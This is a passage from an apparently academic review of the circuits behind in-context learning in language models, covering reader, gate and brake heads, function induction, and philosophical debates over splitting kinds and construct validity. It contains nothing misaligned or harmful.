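3. Reader heads compare that class with the class stored at each label and copy the labels that match.
4. A gate lets the readers attend to the labels once some label has appeared twice.
5. Brake heads push against the label that appeared most recently.

### Storing a class with each label

If this is right, the residual stream at each label token contains both the label and the class of the sentence before it. A reader head's keys should then encode the class and determine where the head attends, while its values encode the label and determine what it copies. Gao and Gao tested this by changing either the labels or a sentence.

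Swapping the labels *foo* and *bar* in Qwen had a 7.18-nat effect. Patching only the values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 86% of it, while patching random sets of heads changed almost nothing. In the eight reader heads that distinguished the classes most sharply, the new values moved the margin 2.16 nats towards the swapped answer, while the new keys moved it 0.56 nats away from it.

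The researchers then kept the labels unchanged and replaced one example sentence with a sentence of the opposite class, which lowered the margin by 2.87 nats. This time, patching the keys of the same eight heads lowered it by 0.55 nats, and patching their values raised it by 0.10. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08 nats, so the margin depends on the sentence's class, not its exact wording.

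The evidence for particular writer heads is weaker. About twenty heads in layers 10 to 23 together accounted for 64–92% of the effect, but no single head accounted for more than 5%. Removing six of them did no more damage than removing six random heads.

A better test of the stored class used distinctions, such as the third letter of a word, that the model never learned to label however many examples it saw. When the researchers added a class signal by hand at both the matching labels and the query, accuracy on these prompts rose from 50% to 71%. Adding it in only one of these places had little effect. So the rest of the circuit could use a class signal that the model had failed to produce itself.

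### Matching and copying

Replacing the last sentence with one of the opposite class changed the margin by 1.33 nats. Patching the outputs of two heads, in layers 22 and 23, reproduced 0.53 nats of that change, or 40%. Random pairs of heads from the same layers reproduced less than 0.05 nats.

About ninety heads in the upper layers act as readers. Removing twenty of them lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, roughly the model's whole average margin with twelve examples, while removing twenty random heads changed it by 0.02. The most important reader accounted for only 0.09 nats, so a search for one crucial head would have missed nearly all of them. These heads resemble one found by Olsson and colleagues that matches pairs of words by type.

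To trace what happens next, Gao and Gao replaced the outputs of the twenty readers with their outputs on a prompt with the opposite answer. This accounted for 1.08 nats of the 1.80-nat difference between the two prompts. They then held the inputs to later layers fixed and found that about a quarter of the readers' effect passed through later attention heads and about 40% through later MLPs. The rest reached the logits directly.

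### The gate

Qwen gave the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60–80% with two, as in the film reviews, and 96% with six. It could still give the right label when that label appeared only once, as long as other labels in the prompt repeated, so it seemed to be responding to repetition in the prompt as a whole.

Gao and Gao traced part of this response to sixteen heads in early layers that attend from a label to earlier copies of the same label. These heads contribute to a signal at the final arrow that averaged 18.3 when labels repeated and −20.9 when they did not. With repeated labels, removing the sixteen heads lowered the signal to −0.3, while removing sixteen random heads changed it by at most 0.7. The heads therefore account for about half of the difference between repeated and unrepeated labels, and the source of the other half is unknown.

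The signal works through the softmax. A reader with nothing to copy still has to attend somewhere, and it puts most of its attention on the first token of the prompt, which researchers call the attention sink. If only the labels and the sink matter, the share of attention on the matching labels is:

m = n·e^L / (n·e^L + k + e^S)

Here n is the number of matching labels and k is the number of other labels. L and S are the attention scores of a matching label and of the sink, measured relative to the other labels. Suppose two labels match and two do not, with L = 1 and S = 4. The matching labels get 5.4 / (5.4 + 2 + 54.6), or about 9% of the attention. If the gate lowers S to 1, they get 5.4 / (5.4 + 2 + 2.7), or about 54%. The readers now attend mostly to the matching labels, even though L has not changed.

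Adding the signal to prompts without repeated labels lowered the sink's score relative to the matching labels by 1.75 to 3.65 nats in three strong readers. Adding a random direction of the same length changed it by at most 0.2 nats.

The gate's effect on the answer is harder to trace. With the sixteen heads removed, a double dose of the signal raised the margin on these prompts by 0.90 nats. Removing the signal from the queries of the twenty readers reduced the gain to 0.61, while removing a random direction instead gave a gain of 0.92. About a third of the effect therefore passed through those queries, and the researchers could not find how the rest reached the answer.

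An experiment with small transformers suggests why a gate might develop. When Gao and Gao trained them on prompts where the examples always gave the right answer, no gate appeared. They then made the answer unpredictable whenever no label repeated, so repetition became a sign that the examples were worth following. Four of five networks learned this version of the task, and all four developed a gate.

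### The brakes

Reader heads attend more to recent labels, and the last label's attention score is 0.5 to 0.85 nats higher than the first's. Qwen's 24 brake heads counter this. Without them, the model was biased toward whichever label came last.

Removing the brakes also raised the average margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for removing 24 random heads. Correcting for order can't fully explain this increase. If the latest label is right about as often as it is wrong, removing heads that only correct for order should help on some prompts and hurt on others, leaving the average about the same. The brakes probably also suppress the correct label in general.

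### How much of the behaviour the circuit explains

Gao and Gao tested whether the heads they had named were enough by keeping only those heads active at the final arrow and replacing the outputs of all the others with outputs from similar prompts. An early list of 79 heads preserved about 60% of the margin. The final list has 189 of the model's 1,152 heads. With *foo* and *bar* as labels, these heads produced a margin 0.89 nats higher than the intact model's, while a random set of the same size produced a margin 0.64 nats lower.

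The named heads are therefore sufficient for the task, but they don't reproduce the model exactly. The margin rose because the heads left out include other heads that lower it. The test also left every head active at the example reviews and their labels, so it checks whether the named heads can read the stored classes, but not whether they can write them.

The task is also narrow. The prompts used short sentences, usually no more than twelve examples and, in nearly all the tests, only two classes. When the researchers fitted a fuller version of the attention formula on prompts with twelve examples and applied it to prompts with eighteen, it overestimated the attention to matching labels for over 90% of heads. The largest model they studied had eight billion weights. The work is also a recent preprint, so other groups have had little time to check it.

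### The same steps in three models

All three models keep the label in the values and the class in the keys, and in all three the readers copy labels with a matching class. The models differ in how they divide up the work:

| | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class of the last sentence | Two heads carry 40% of the effect | Spread over many heads | Spread over many heads |
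| Share of a change in class carried by twenty readers | 60% | All | 45% |
| Route from the readers to the answer | Partly through later layers | Partly through later layers | Direct |

Llama's gate is weaker than Qwen's. When no label repeated, Llama answered with a label from the prompt 67% of the time, compared with 10% for Qwen. In all three models, removing the heads that detect repeated labels weakened the gate signal on prompts with repeats. But in SmolLM3, removing these heads raised the margin by 0.90 nats instead of lowering it, perhaps because they also carry other information. Llama's brakes were too weak to stand out individually, but removing the top 24 together raised its margin by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for random heads.

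The most surprising difference is that, in Llama, the sixteen heads with the highest scores on a standard induction test reduce the readers' attention to the labels. Removing these heads moved the readers' attention from the sink to the labels and raised the margin by about one nat. The readers themselves do something very close to induction, matching on a class instead of a token, so an ablation study of only the sixteen heads would misleadingly suggest that induction interferes with this task.

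Gao and Gao also tested saved versions of two OLMo-2 models from different points in training. The earliest versions could already copy repeated labels. The seven-billion-weight model could match labels by class after 630 billion tokens, while the one-billion-weight model never learned to. This order fits the idea that the readers build on copying, but the test used only thirty prompts per version, and observing an ordinary training run can't confirm that one depends on the other.

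### Labels that already have a meaning

With labels such as *animal* and *food*, both the examples and the words' usual meanings affect the answer. Gao and Gao separated these influences by giving each prompt twice, once with the natural labels and once with the two labels swapped. With natural labels, the influences agree, and with swapped labels they conflict:

natural margin = R + P

swapped margin = R − P

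R, the part that follows the demonstrations, is half the sum of the two margins, and P, the word-meaning part, is half their difference. In Qwen3-4B, the margins were 5.40 and 0.35 nats, so R was about 2.87 and P about 2.52. The two parts were also similar in size in SmolLM3 and Llama. Any pair of margins can be split this way, so the split doesn't show that two separate mechanisms produce the parts.

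The researchers repeated the measurement in four sizes of Qwen3. The last column adds up how much P rose when they removed, one at a time, the heads that restrain it:

| Weights | Natural margin | Swapped margin | Demonstration part (R) | Word-meaning part (P) | Restraint on P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.73 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 | 2.06 |
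| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 | 3.61 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 4.03 |

Both parts grew with model size, but R grew faster. When the labels are swapped, the two parts cancel out in the smallest model, while in the largest the effect of the examples is larger by about one nat. Wei and colleagues described following reversed labels as an ability that emerges with size. But in the Qwen3 models, the readers, the brakes and the gate were already present at 0.6 billion weights, and their relative strength changed as the models got larger. Four models from one family can't show whether the same is true of much larger ones.

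Gao and Gao conclude that the word-meaning part lies outside the circuit. Removing the MLPs outside the circuit reduced the margin by 3.8 nats with natural labels and only 1.1 with arbitrary ones. But before the removal, the margin was about three times as large with natural labels, so the two losses are similar in proportion. Removing the unnamed heads in late layers raised P by about 2 nats. Those heads suppress the word-meaning part, so they can't be its main source, but this result doesn't identify the source.

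The results for the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B point to some overlap. P stayed about the same when only the 189 named heads were active at the final arrow, but fell by 5.98 of its 6.75 nats when a random set of 189 heads was used instead. The effect of word meaning must therefore depend on some of the named heads. One likely reason is that the model needs the information that the last sentence is about an animal before the meaning of *animal* can help, and the query heads supply it. P may well come from outside the stored labels, but it seems to share part of their route to the answer.

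### Combining information across examples

In the film reviews, each label stores the class of its own sentence. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can also process each example separately when every example illustrates the same task, such as naming capitals. The researchers studied Gemma-2 2B, a Google model with about two billion weights, on five tasks. They blocked communication between two positions by replacing the keys and values that one received from the other with those from a prompt of random words.

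Their simplest circuit allowed each example output to attend to its own input, and the last separator to attend to the query and all the example outputs. A larger circuit also let examples attend to earlier examples. Accuracy with ten examples was as follows:

| Task | Full model | Examples processed separately | With links between examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | 99% | 55% | 97% |
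| Capital cities | 88% | 41% | 80% |
| Past tenses | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| A person's sport | 91% | 80% | 87% |

The fifth task, copying a word, needed no links. In the capital-city task, the links mattered less in larger models. Gemma-2 27B named 80% of capitals correctly with separate processing, compared with 89% for the full model.

The links mostly carry information to later examples about the type of input or output, such as countries or cities. Information about the task then moves from the example outputs to the last separator. The attention heads with the highest function vector (FV) scores mostly act at this last step, so the information they carry has often already passed between examples.

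Bakalova and colleagues also replaced the information at this step with information from wrongly paired examples, such as France with London. Performance collapsed on four tasks, but on the sports task the model kept over 90% of its accuracy, so examples containing people and sports were enough there, even when wrongly paired. This is task recognition in Pan and colleagues' sense. The same circuit depended on the pairing for some tasks but not for others, which may be one reason random labels do little harm in some studies.

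The links also help the model handle ambiguous examples. Verbs like *put* are the same in the present and past tense, so they fit both copying and the past-tense task. With seven such verbs among ten examples, the full model reached 95% accuracy, but separate processing reached only 56%. A circuit with more links reached 90%, but its accuracy fell to 46% when the researchers replaced the information from the three clear examples with information from a prompt that contained only clear examples. The replacements were valid examples of the task, so the model had apparently represented the original clear examples differently because of the ambiguous ones around them, in a way that helped them outweigh the misleading evidence.

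### Adding a step to a familiar task

For off-by-one addition (1+1=3, 2+2=5), *Function Induction and Task Generalization* traces the extra +1 step in Gemma-2 9B to two main groups of heads. At each example answer, previous-token heads attend to the equals sign just before it, where the model has probably already computed the ordinary sum. The researchers suggest that these heads register the difference between the expected answer and the actual one, such as 2 and 3 in the first example. At the last equals sign, six function induction heads attend to the earlier answers and add the +1 step.

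Removing the six heads reduced accuracy from 86% to zero, and the model went back to ordinary addition. Removing the eight previous-token heads reduced accuracy to 4%. Removing equal numbers of random heads had little effect. No single head carries the whole function. For example, one makes the next number up more likely, while another makes the number below less likely.

The same six heads contribute to other tasks that involve a shift. Removing them cut accuracy on a cipher that moves each letter two places, and on multiple-choice questions where the model had to reply with the letter after the right answer. The heads helped less with addition in base 8, where the ordinary sum needs correcting only when there is a carry. The model had learned a shift but not when to use it, and on two kinds of problem that needed a correction, it made none in 68% and 83% of cases.

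The whole circuit recovered 78.4% of the model's preference for the off-by-one answer over the ordinary one, so some of the mechanism is still missing. In Llama-2-7B, the function induction heads were in much later layers than the ten strongest FV heads found by Todd and colleagues, and the two sets had no heads in common. But Todd and colleagues had selected FV heads using one-step tasks. Heads that add a second step may do the same kind of work in later layers, after the first step is complete.

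### One operation or a loose description?

Induction heads match a token and retrieve what followed it, while readers match a class and retrieve a label. The other two circuits also end with heads that attend to earlier examples and retrieve information from them, so all four arguably perform the same match-and-retrieve operation with different keys.

The trouble is that every attention head compares a query with keys and averages the corresponding values, so "match and retrieve" describes attention in general. To say more than that, the hypothesis must specify what a head compares and predict that changing it will redirect the head's attention. By that standard, the evidence for the four circuits is uneven:

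| Heads | What they compare | What they retrieve | Result of changing the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | The current token and the token before each earlier position | The token that followed | Attention follows the repeated token |
| Readers in Qwen3-4B | The class of the query and the class stored at each label | A label | The answer shifts towards the other label |
| Heads that collect task information in Gemma-2 2B | Unknown, possibly separators | Information about the task | No clear effect |
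| Function induction heads in Gemma-2 9B | Not analysed | Part of the "+1" step | Not tested |

In Gemma-2 2B, Bakalova and colleagues replaced the keys or the queries at the last step with those from other examples of the same task. Accuracy on capital cities was 80% before and 81% after. The heads therefore don't favour examples that resemble the query, whereas a reader in the film-review task must. The researchers leave open the possibility that the heads still match something every example shares, such as the separator before each output.

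The tasks could explain the difference. With *foo* and *bar*, half the examples give the wrong label for the query, so the model has to choose among them. Every capitals example indicates the same task, so choosing among them would not help. The same heads might become selective in a prompt that mixed two tasks, but neither study tested this.

The off-by-one circuit resembles the induction circuit more in its layout than in its matching. In the standard induction circuit, the previous-token head changes the *keys* that the later head uses to find the right place. In off-by-one addition, the researchers traced the previous-token heads' influence to the *values*, which affect what the later heads copy. For that, it would be enough for the later heads to attend to all the earlier answers, without comparing the current sum to the earlier ones.

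The narrow version of the hypothesis therefore fits induction heads and the readers, which both select a position by its content. So far, "match and retrieve" only describes the shape of the other two circuits. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) describes a method that could help separate the cases. The method compares a head's output with what its average behaviour would predict, then divides the difference into a part due to unusual attention and a part due to unusual values. The difference should come mainly from attention in heads that choose between examples, and mainly from values in heads that collect task information from every example.

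## When several mechanisms make several constructs

Even a complete map of a model's circuits would not settle how many abilities those circuits make up. An oven's heating element and thermostat work differently and can break separately, but we still say the oven has one ability to bake. Yet when neuroscientists found separate mechanisms behind memory, they concluded that memory was more than one thing. This is kind splitting, or replacing one scientific category with several because its members turn out to depend on different mechanisms. A kind is a category that helps people explain and predict, such as gold or measles. Things that weigh less than a kilogram are a category but not a kind, because we can infer little else about a thing from its membership.

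### Memory and the self

The best-known case in the argument about memory is a patient whom researchers call H. M. To relieve his life-threatening epilepsy, surgeons removed the hippocampus on both sides of his brain. Afterwards he could not retain new facts or events (declarative memory), but he could still learn new skills (procedural memory). The philosopher Carl Craver (2004), in *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*, sets out the argument that researchers have built on this case and on studies of animals:

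1. Declarative and procedural memory can fail independently of each other.
2. If two phenomena can fail independently, they have distinct realisers. A realiser is whatever in the brain produces the phenomenon.
3. Declarative and procedural memory therefore have distinct realisers.
4. Each instance of a natural kind has only one realiser. Where there are two, there are two kinds.
5. Declarative and procedural memory are therefore distinct kinds.

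Plaut's reading network is a problem for step 2, because different damage affected concrete and abstract words differently even though the network had no separate component for either. Craver focuses on step 4, which he calls "No Dissociable Realization", and shows that the same step leads to a much stranger conclusion about the self.

The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran argued that the self is an illusion, based partly on evidence from vision. A circle looks larger among small circles than among large ones. But when people reach for a poker chip in the central circle's place, they open their fingers to the correct width. He also cited DF, a patient with brain damage from carbon monoxide, who can't recognise shapes by sight but can put a letter through a slot without error. Conscious recognition and visual control of the hand therefore seem to depend on separate systems, and Ramachandran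 concluded that no single entity in the brain corresponds to the self.

Craver considers this evidence at least as good as the evidence about memory, but he rejects the conclusion. An entity includes everything inside its boundaries, so it normally contains many independent mechanisms. A mouse, for example, contains countless independent mechanisms and is still one kind of animal. An activity includes only the parts that help to explain it, and some parts that explain procedural memory have nothing to do with declarative memory. Finding separate mechanisms can therefore be a reason to split an activity, but is rarely a reason to split an entity. Craver treats the self as an entity with many loosely connected capacities, one of which H. M. lost without losing his self.

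In-context learning is something a model does, so on this distinction it is closer to memory than to a mouse. It could still be a single ability. Each of a person's kidneys can fail without the other, but nobody distinguishes left-kidney from right-kidney filtering, because both kidneys do the same job in the same way. Craver argues that people split an activity only when they can also distinguish its parts by context, such as what triggers them and what they are for, and by history. The two forms of memory pass this test. People acquire procedural memories by doing things and declarative memories by encountering facts and events. Procedural memory also appeared earlier in evolution (even sea slugs have it) and develops earlier in children.

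### Jade and money

H. M. lost one of two realisers that most people have together. A kind can also have different realisers in different cases, which philosophers call multiple realisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the example of pain, which might be a brain state in a mammal and an electronic state in a suitably programmed computer. Both arrangements occur in language models. Induction heads and function vector (FV) heads coexist in one model, while the film-review task is split differently among components in Qwen and Llama.

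Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, used jade to argue that multiple realisation counts against treating a category as a scientific kind. "Jade" is one name for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in chemical composition. Suppose a geologist examines a thousand pieces of jade and finds them all green, then learns that every one was jadeite. The sample now gives little reason to expect nephrite to be green. Jade is therefore not projectible, the term philosophers use for a category in which findings about some members support predictions about the others.

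Pain may fail as well if it depends on very different physical states in different creatures. Philosophers had used multiple realisation to argue that psychology doesn't reduce to physical science. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability*, Kim reversed this argument. He concluded that multiple realisation would leave psychological kinds "disqualified as proper scientific kinds". McClamrock quotes this conclusion in *Emergence Unscathed* to reject it.

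The argument that Kim reversed goes back to Fodor (1974). Fodor accepted that everything psychology studies might be physical, but denied that psychological theories must therefore reduce to physical ones. Millikan (1999), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, gives a simple case of successful reduction. Cooks know that baking soda bubbles when they mix it with something sour. Chemistry explains this by identifying each kitchen category with one chemical category: baking soda with sodium bicarbonate, sourness with hydrogen ions, and the gas in the bubbles with carbon dioxide.

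Fodor's best-known counterexample was money. Coins, banknotes and cheques have almost nothing physical in common, but economists can state useful laws about monetary exchange. If they dropped "money" because physics has no matching category, they would lose those laws and gain nothing.

Whether a category is useful depends on whether the differences between its realisers affect the predictions people want to make, not just on how many realisers it has. Money and jade are therefore useful categories for some questions and not others. A shopkeeper can treat cash and bank transfers alike when adding up the day's takings, but not when working out what a flood could destroy. A jeweller may only need to know that a bracelet is jade to price it, while a mineralogist needs to know which mineral it is.

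### Where one mechanism ends

Richard Boyd's homeostatic property cluster theory explains why some categories support predictions. According to Boyd, the members of a kind share a cluster of properties that some mechanism tends to keep together, though no member needs to have all of them. *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* (2026) applies this to medicine. A disease's symptoms, biological signs, response to treatment and likely course tend to occur together because they all stem from the same disturbance in the body, so a doctor who recognises a disease from its symptoms can predict which drug will help.

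The theory seems to offer a simple way to correct categories, but it works only if there is an objective way to count mechanisms. Onishi and Serpico (2021), in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, illustrate it with mental disorders. Psychiatrists should split schizophrenia into two disorders if they found two kinds of mechanism behind it, and combine major and minor depression if they found one kind behind both.

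Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, argues that counting them always involves some element of convention. Onishi and Serpico divide his argument into three problems, which everyday cases can illustrate:

- Someone has to decide what belongs to the mechanism. A person repairing a kettle can ignore the power station, but a person planning for a power cut can't.
- Someone has to choose how much detail to include. Petrol and diesel engines both burn fuel in a cylinder to push a piston. In more detail, a petrol engine ignites the fuel with a spark, while a diesel engine ignites it by compression.
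- Causes, internal mechanisms and visible properties don't always match one to one. Different causes can lead to one internal mechanism, and one cause can lead to several, as in late-stage syphilis. Doctors who want to prevent an illness may therefore group cases differently from those who want to treat it.

Whether two attention heads count as the same mechanism depends on how detailed the description is. An induction head and a reader head are the same mechanism if both are described as "match and retrieve", but different mechanisms if the description includes what each head matches.

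Splitting is still not arbitrary, because once someone has chosen a purpose, which parts affect the result is a matter of fact. After considering two alternatives to Boyd's theory, Onishi and Serpico conclude that no satisfactory account of kinds can leave out human interests entirely. Muhammad Ali Khalidi treats kinds as highly connected points in a network of causes, but researchers must still choose which network to draw. Matthew Slater requires only that a cluster of properties be stable, whatever causes it. Onishi and Serpico think this requirement is too weak, because some scientific inferences depend on what produces the cluster.

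Boyd also allowed that more than one cause can hold a cluster together. Discovering a second mechanism therefore isn't automatically a reason to split a kind. If both mechanisms support the same cluster, the category may be as useful as before.

### Splitting a category and dropping its name

Piccinini and Scott (2006), in *Splitting Concepts*, require more than the presence of two mechanisms as evidence of several constructs. They ask whether concepts, the mental representations people use to think about categories, are of several kinds. Their two grounds for saying so are that psychologists need different kinds of representation to explain different sets of phenomena, and that they need them to explain how people respond to different kinds of category. A person might, for example, recognise a dog by its resemblance to familiar dogs but identify a prime number by a rule.

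In both arguments, a split requires something that a single kind of representation can't explain, and the mind must also process the representations independently. Piccinini and Scott leave it to future research to establish whether either argument is sound.

Scientists can divide a category into several kinds and still keep its name. They still speak of memory, adding an adjective when the difference matters, and jewellers still sell both jadeite and nephrite as jade. A shared name becomes a problem when people rely on it to assume that a finding about one member of the category applies to another. A doctor who heard only that H. M. had "lost his memory" might wrongly assume that he couldn't learn a new skill. There is little reason to drop the shared name if an adjective prevents such mistakes, but separate names are safer if people keep making them.

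Yin and Steinhardt advise researchers to stop using "in-context learning" for both few-shot accuracy and token-loss difference. This advice is about terminology, and it could be good even if both measures depended on one closely connected system, because a result on one measure may not carry over to the other.

### What makes a test valid

Psychologists face the same problem when they ask whether a test measures one attribute or several. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed answering it with what they called a nomological network. "Nomological" means "lawful" (Trochim, *The Nomological Network*), and the network consists of the laws that connect a construct with other constructs and with things researchers can observe.

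For anxiety, the network might include the claims that anxiety rises before an exam, speeds up the heart and makes it harder to sleep. If scores on a questionnaire follow this pattern, that is evidence that the questionnaire measures anxiety. If half the questions follow the pattern and the other half mainly track physical tiredness, the total score probably combines two constructs.

This takes a lot of work because each link needs its own evidence. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers have followed the recommendation, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

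Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, instead define validity in terms of causes. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. A thermometer measures temperature because changes in temperature cause changes in its reading.

The definition rules out measures that merely correlate with what they are meant to measure. In a primary school, children with bigger feet tend to read better because they are older. Shoe size predicts reading scores, but learning to read doesn't make anyone's feet grow, so shoe size is not a measure of reading. Cronbach and Meehl could also exclude it by using a network that included age, but Borsboom and colleagues exclude it by definition.

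In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, the same three psychologists warn that an attribute can explain differences *between* people without explaining what happens *within* any one of them. Fitness may explain why some runners finish ahead of others, but it doesn't describe how any runner's muscles produce a stride. To explain that, researchers need a model of the process within the individual. Similarly, a correlation between two scores across a hundred language models doesn't show that one mechanism produces both scores inside each model.

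### Constructs that cause and constructs that add up

The thermometer is an example of a construct that causes its indicators, which are the observable things that researchers use to measure it. In its simplest form, each indicator xᵢ depends on the construct η and on some error:

xᵢ = λᵢ·η + εᵢ

Here λᵢ is how strongly the construct affects the indicator. If two thermometers are in the same bath and one reading rises while the other falls, at least one thermometer is not measuring the water's temperature properly.

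Other constructs are composed of their indicators. Researchers often calculate socioeconomic status from income, education and occupation:

C = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_k x_k

The weights w set how much each indicator counts. A pay rise increases a person's status on this index, but a higher index score doesn't cause a pay rise. The indicators also don't have to correlate, so a poorly paid scholar and a rich school-leaver don't show that the index is broken, whereas disagreement between the thermometers does show that something is wrong.

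A weak correlation between two measures therefore counts against the idea that one attribute causes both, but not against a construct deliberately composed from them. Defending a composed construct instead requires explaining why its indicators belong together and why they have these weights. Composed constructs also fit awkwardly with Borsboom and colleagues' definition of validity, because no separate attribute called "status" needs to exist and produce people's incomes and schooling. A composed index can still be useful for predicting, for example, people's health.

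### Four relations between mechanisms

People can mean quite different things when they say that several mechanisms produce an ability. The mechanisms can relate to each other in at least four ways:

| Relation | Everyday example | If one mechanism fails |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative routes to the same result | Finding the way home from a memorised list of turns or from a mental map | The other can still produce the result |
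| Parts in sequence | A coffee machine that grinds beans and then brews them | There is no result |
| Parallel contributions that add up | Two incomes in one household | The total shrinks |
| Successive stages of development | Sounding out words at first and recognising them at sight later | The effect depends on when it fails |

The best case for splitting a construct is when alternative mechanisms produce the same result but work differently. A person with a list of turns and a person with a mental map can both get home on an ordinary day, but if a road is closed, only the person with the map can work out a detour. "Can find the way home" therefore covers two abilities, and knowing which one a person has helps predict whether they will get home when a road is closed. Two copies of the same list, like two kidneys, would give the traveller a spare but not a second ability.

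The coffee machine shows how parts in sequence can look like separate abilities. If the grinder breaks, the machine can't grind beans but can still brew pre-ground coffee. If the heater breaks, the machine can grind but not brew. This double dissociation justifies describing grinding and brewing as separate steps. It doesn't show that the machine has two ways to turn beans into coffee, because each cup made from beans needs both steps.

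Craver imagines two mechanisms that are each necessary for an activity but behave only erratically without each other. He suggests that if nobody can say what activity either mechanism performs alone, this may matter more than the fact that the two can be separated.

Craver's example of parallel contributions is a pile of sand. The pile's mass is the sum of its grains' masses, but a mixture of ten sizes of grain doesn't have ten kinds of mass. One could also divide the pile in endless other ways, such as into left and right halves or any number of handfuls.

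Reporting the parts of a total separately can still be useful, whether or not they are two kinds of ability. Suppose one household earns 3,000 a month from a factory and 1,000 from a hotel, while the neighbours earn 1,000 from the factory and 3,000 from the hotel. Both can pay the same rent now, but if the factory closes, the first household will have 1,000 left and the second 3,000, so anyone forecasting next year's income needs to know the parts. Gao and Gao's division of the margin is additive in the same way, with a demonstration part and a word-meaning part.

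The weakest grounds for splitting an ability in two are that one mechanism replaced another as the ability developed. If a child stops sounding out words and starts recognising them at sight, the change explains how the child learned to read, but it doesn't give the child two reading abilities. An adult who still sounds out unfamiliar names has kept both methods, so these are alternative routes rather than successive stages.

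A mechanism that another needs in order to develop isn't necessarily a permanent part of the ability, just as a wall may need scaffolding while it is being built but later stand without it. Mechanisms that appear at different times aren't necessarily independent, because the later one may have developed from the earlier one. In discussing memory, Craver uses developmental history to strengthen a case that already rests on separate mechanisms, triggers and roles.

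### Tests for splitting an ability

An ability can involve more than one of these relations, as when a coffee machine has two grinders, so researchers need to test each pair of mechanisms separately. The arguments about kinds and measurement suggest five tests:

1. Disable one mechanism and see whether the other still does something recognisable. If both are necessary for every performance, they are probably parts of one process.
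2. Look for differences in what triggers the mechanisms, what they are for and how they arose. Without such differences, they may simply be duplicates.
3. Check whether findings about one carry over to the other in new situations, as in the case of the closed road. If they don't, people who use a single category will make wrong predictions, and this is the strongest reason to split it.
4. Find out whether one attribute causes the scores or whether the total only adds up several. A total can stay in use, but if its parts change independently, researchers should report them as well.
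5. Redraw the boundaries of the mechanisms and describe them in more or less detail. If the number of kinds changes, whoever proposes the split has to say what purpose it serves.

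## The arguments for splitting, for unity and for a composite ability

Researchers can agree on what an experiment found and still disagree about how many abilities the term "in-context learning" (ICL) covers. Some would replace the term with several constructs. Others consider ICL one ability, regardless of how many circuits carry it out, because they define it by what a model does with its prompt. ICL could also be one ability made of parts.

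### Separate mechanisms, separate constructs

The argument for splitting has four premises:

1. Copying, task recognition and task learning depend on mechanisms that can fail or develop without each other.
2. Different prompts bring them into use.
3. A model's success with one doesn't predict its success with another on new tasks.
4. Abilities that differ in all these ways are separate constructs.

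The fourth premise is reasonable, since it combines several of the tests for splitting an ability. The others need evidence.

There is good evidence for the first premise in the case of copying. Removing induction heads from larger models barely lowers few-shot accuracy, and the HAPAX models lost much of their copying ability but could still do abstractive tasks. Even here the separation is incomplete, because induction and function vector (FV) scores are correlated and many FV heads start out as induction heads during training.

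The evidence is weaker for recognition and learning. Yang, Cho and Inoue's recognition heads find the set of possible labels, which is only part of what Pan and colleagues mean by task recognition. Studies also classify heads inconsistently, so the same head could count as an induction head in one study and an FV head in another.

*Task Schema and Binding* (2025), a preprint, claims a clean double dissociation between knowing the type of task (names go with sports) and knowing a particular pair (Tim goes with basketball). Activation patching in nine models changed the first with 100% success and the second with 62%. Unequal success rates don't establish two mechanisms, because a type of task may be easier to transfer than a particular pair.

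The preprint also argues from behaviour that in-context learning involves more than one mechanism. Models easily learn arbitrary pairs, such as A with 1, but resist a prompt that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. By this argument, a single mechanism would succeed at both or fail at both.

But one rule can produce both results. Suppose a model follows Bayes' rule, and each example multiplies the odds of the new answer by five. If the two answers start out equally likely, one example makes the new answer five times as likely as the other. If Paris starts out 1,000 times as likely as Rome, four examples multiply the odds of Rome by 625, and Paris is still 1.6 times as likely. Different results with different prompts are therefore weak evidence for splitting, even though the second premise is true.

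### What training on one task does for another

The third premise matters most, because a single name does harm when people use it to predict the wrong thing. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, tested it with prompts in which copying and following a rule give different answers. This is a prompt of the same kind:

```
small tep = tep-ka
big lorn = lorn-ul
one mish = mish-ro
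many gav = gav-en
small one bick = bick-ka-ro
small many sull = sull-ka-en
big one parf = parf-ul-ro
big many drim =
```

The first four lines define an ending for each word, so the correct answer is *drim-ul-en*. A model that copies the endings of the closest example, *big one*, will answer *drim-ul-ro*. The researchers compared the probabilities of the two answers:

P(copy) = p(copied answer) / [p(copied answer) + p(correct answer)]

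Six of the 17 models had a P(copy) of at least 0.70, and eight had a P(copy) of at most 0.30. Model size did not explain the difference. A Pythia model with 12 billion weights tended to give the copied answer, while a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion tended to give the correct one.

The researchers then trained models further. For SmolLM2-1.7B, which tended to copy, they replaced 3% of the training text with synthetic documents that defined endings and then used them. After 50 million tokens, P(copy) had fallen from 0.82 to nearly zero. By the end of training, the model wrote the correct form almost every time.

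Suppressing the copying did not have this effect. In a smaller model, the researchers nearly eliminated the attention from ten copy-favouring heads to the misleading ending, but the model still never wrote the correct form. It had to learn to build the correct form as well as stop copying.

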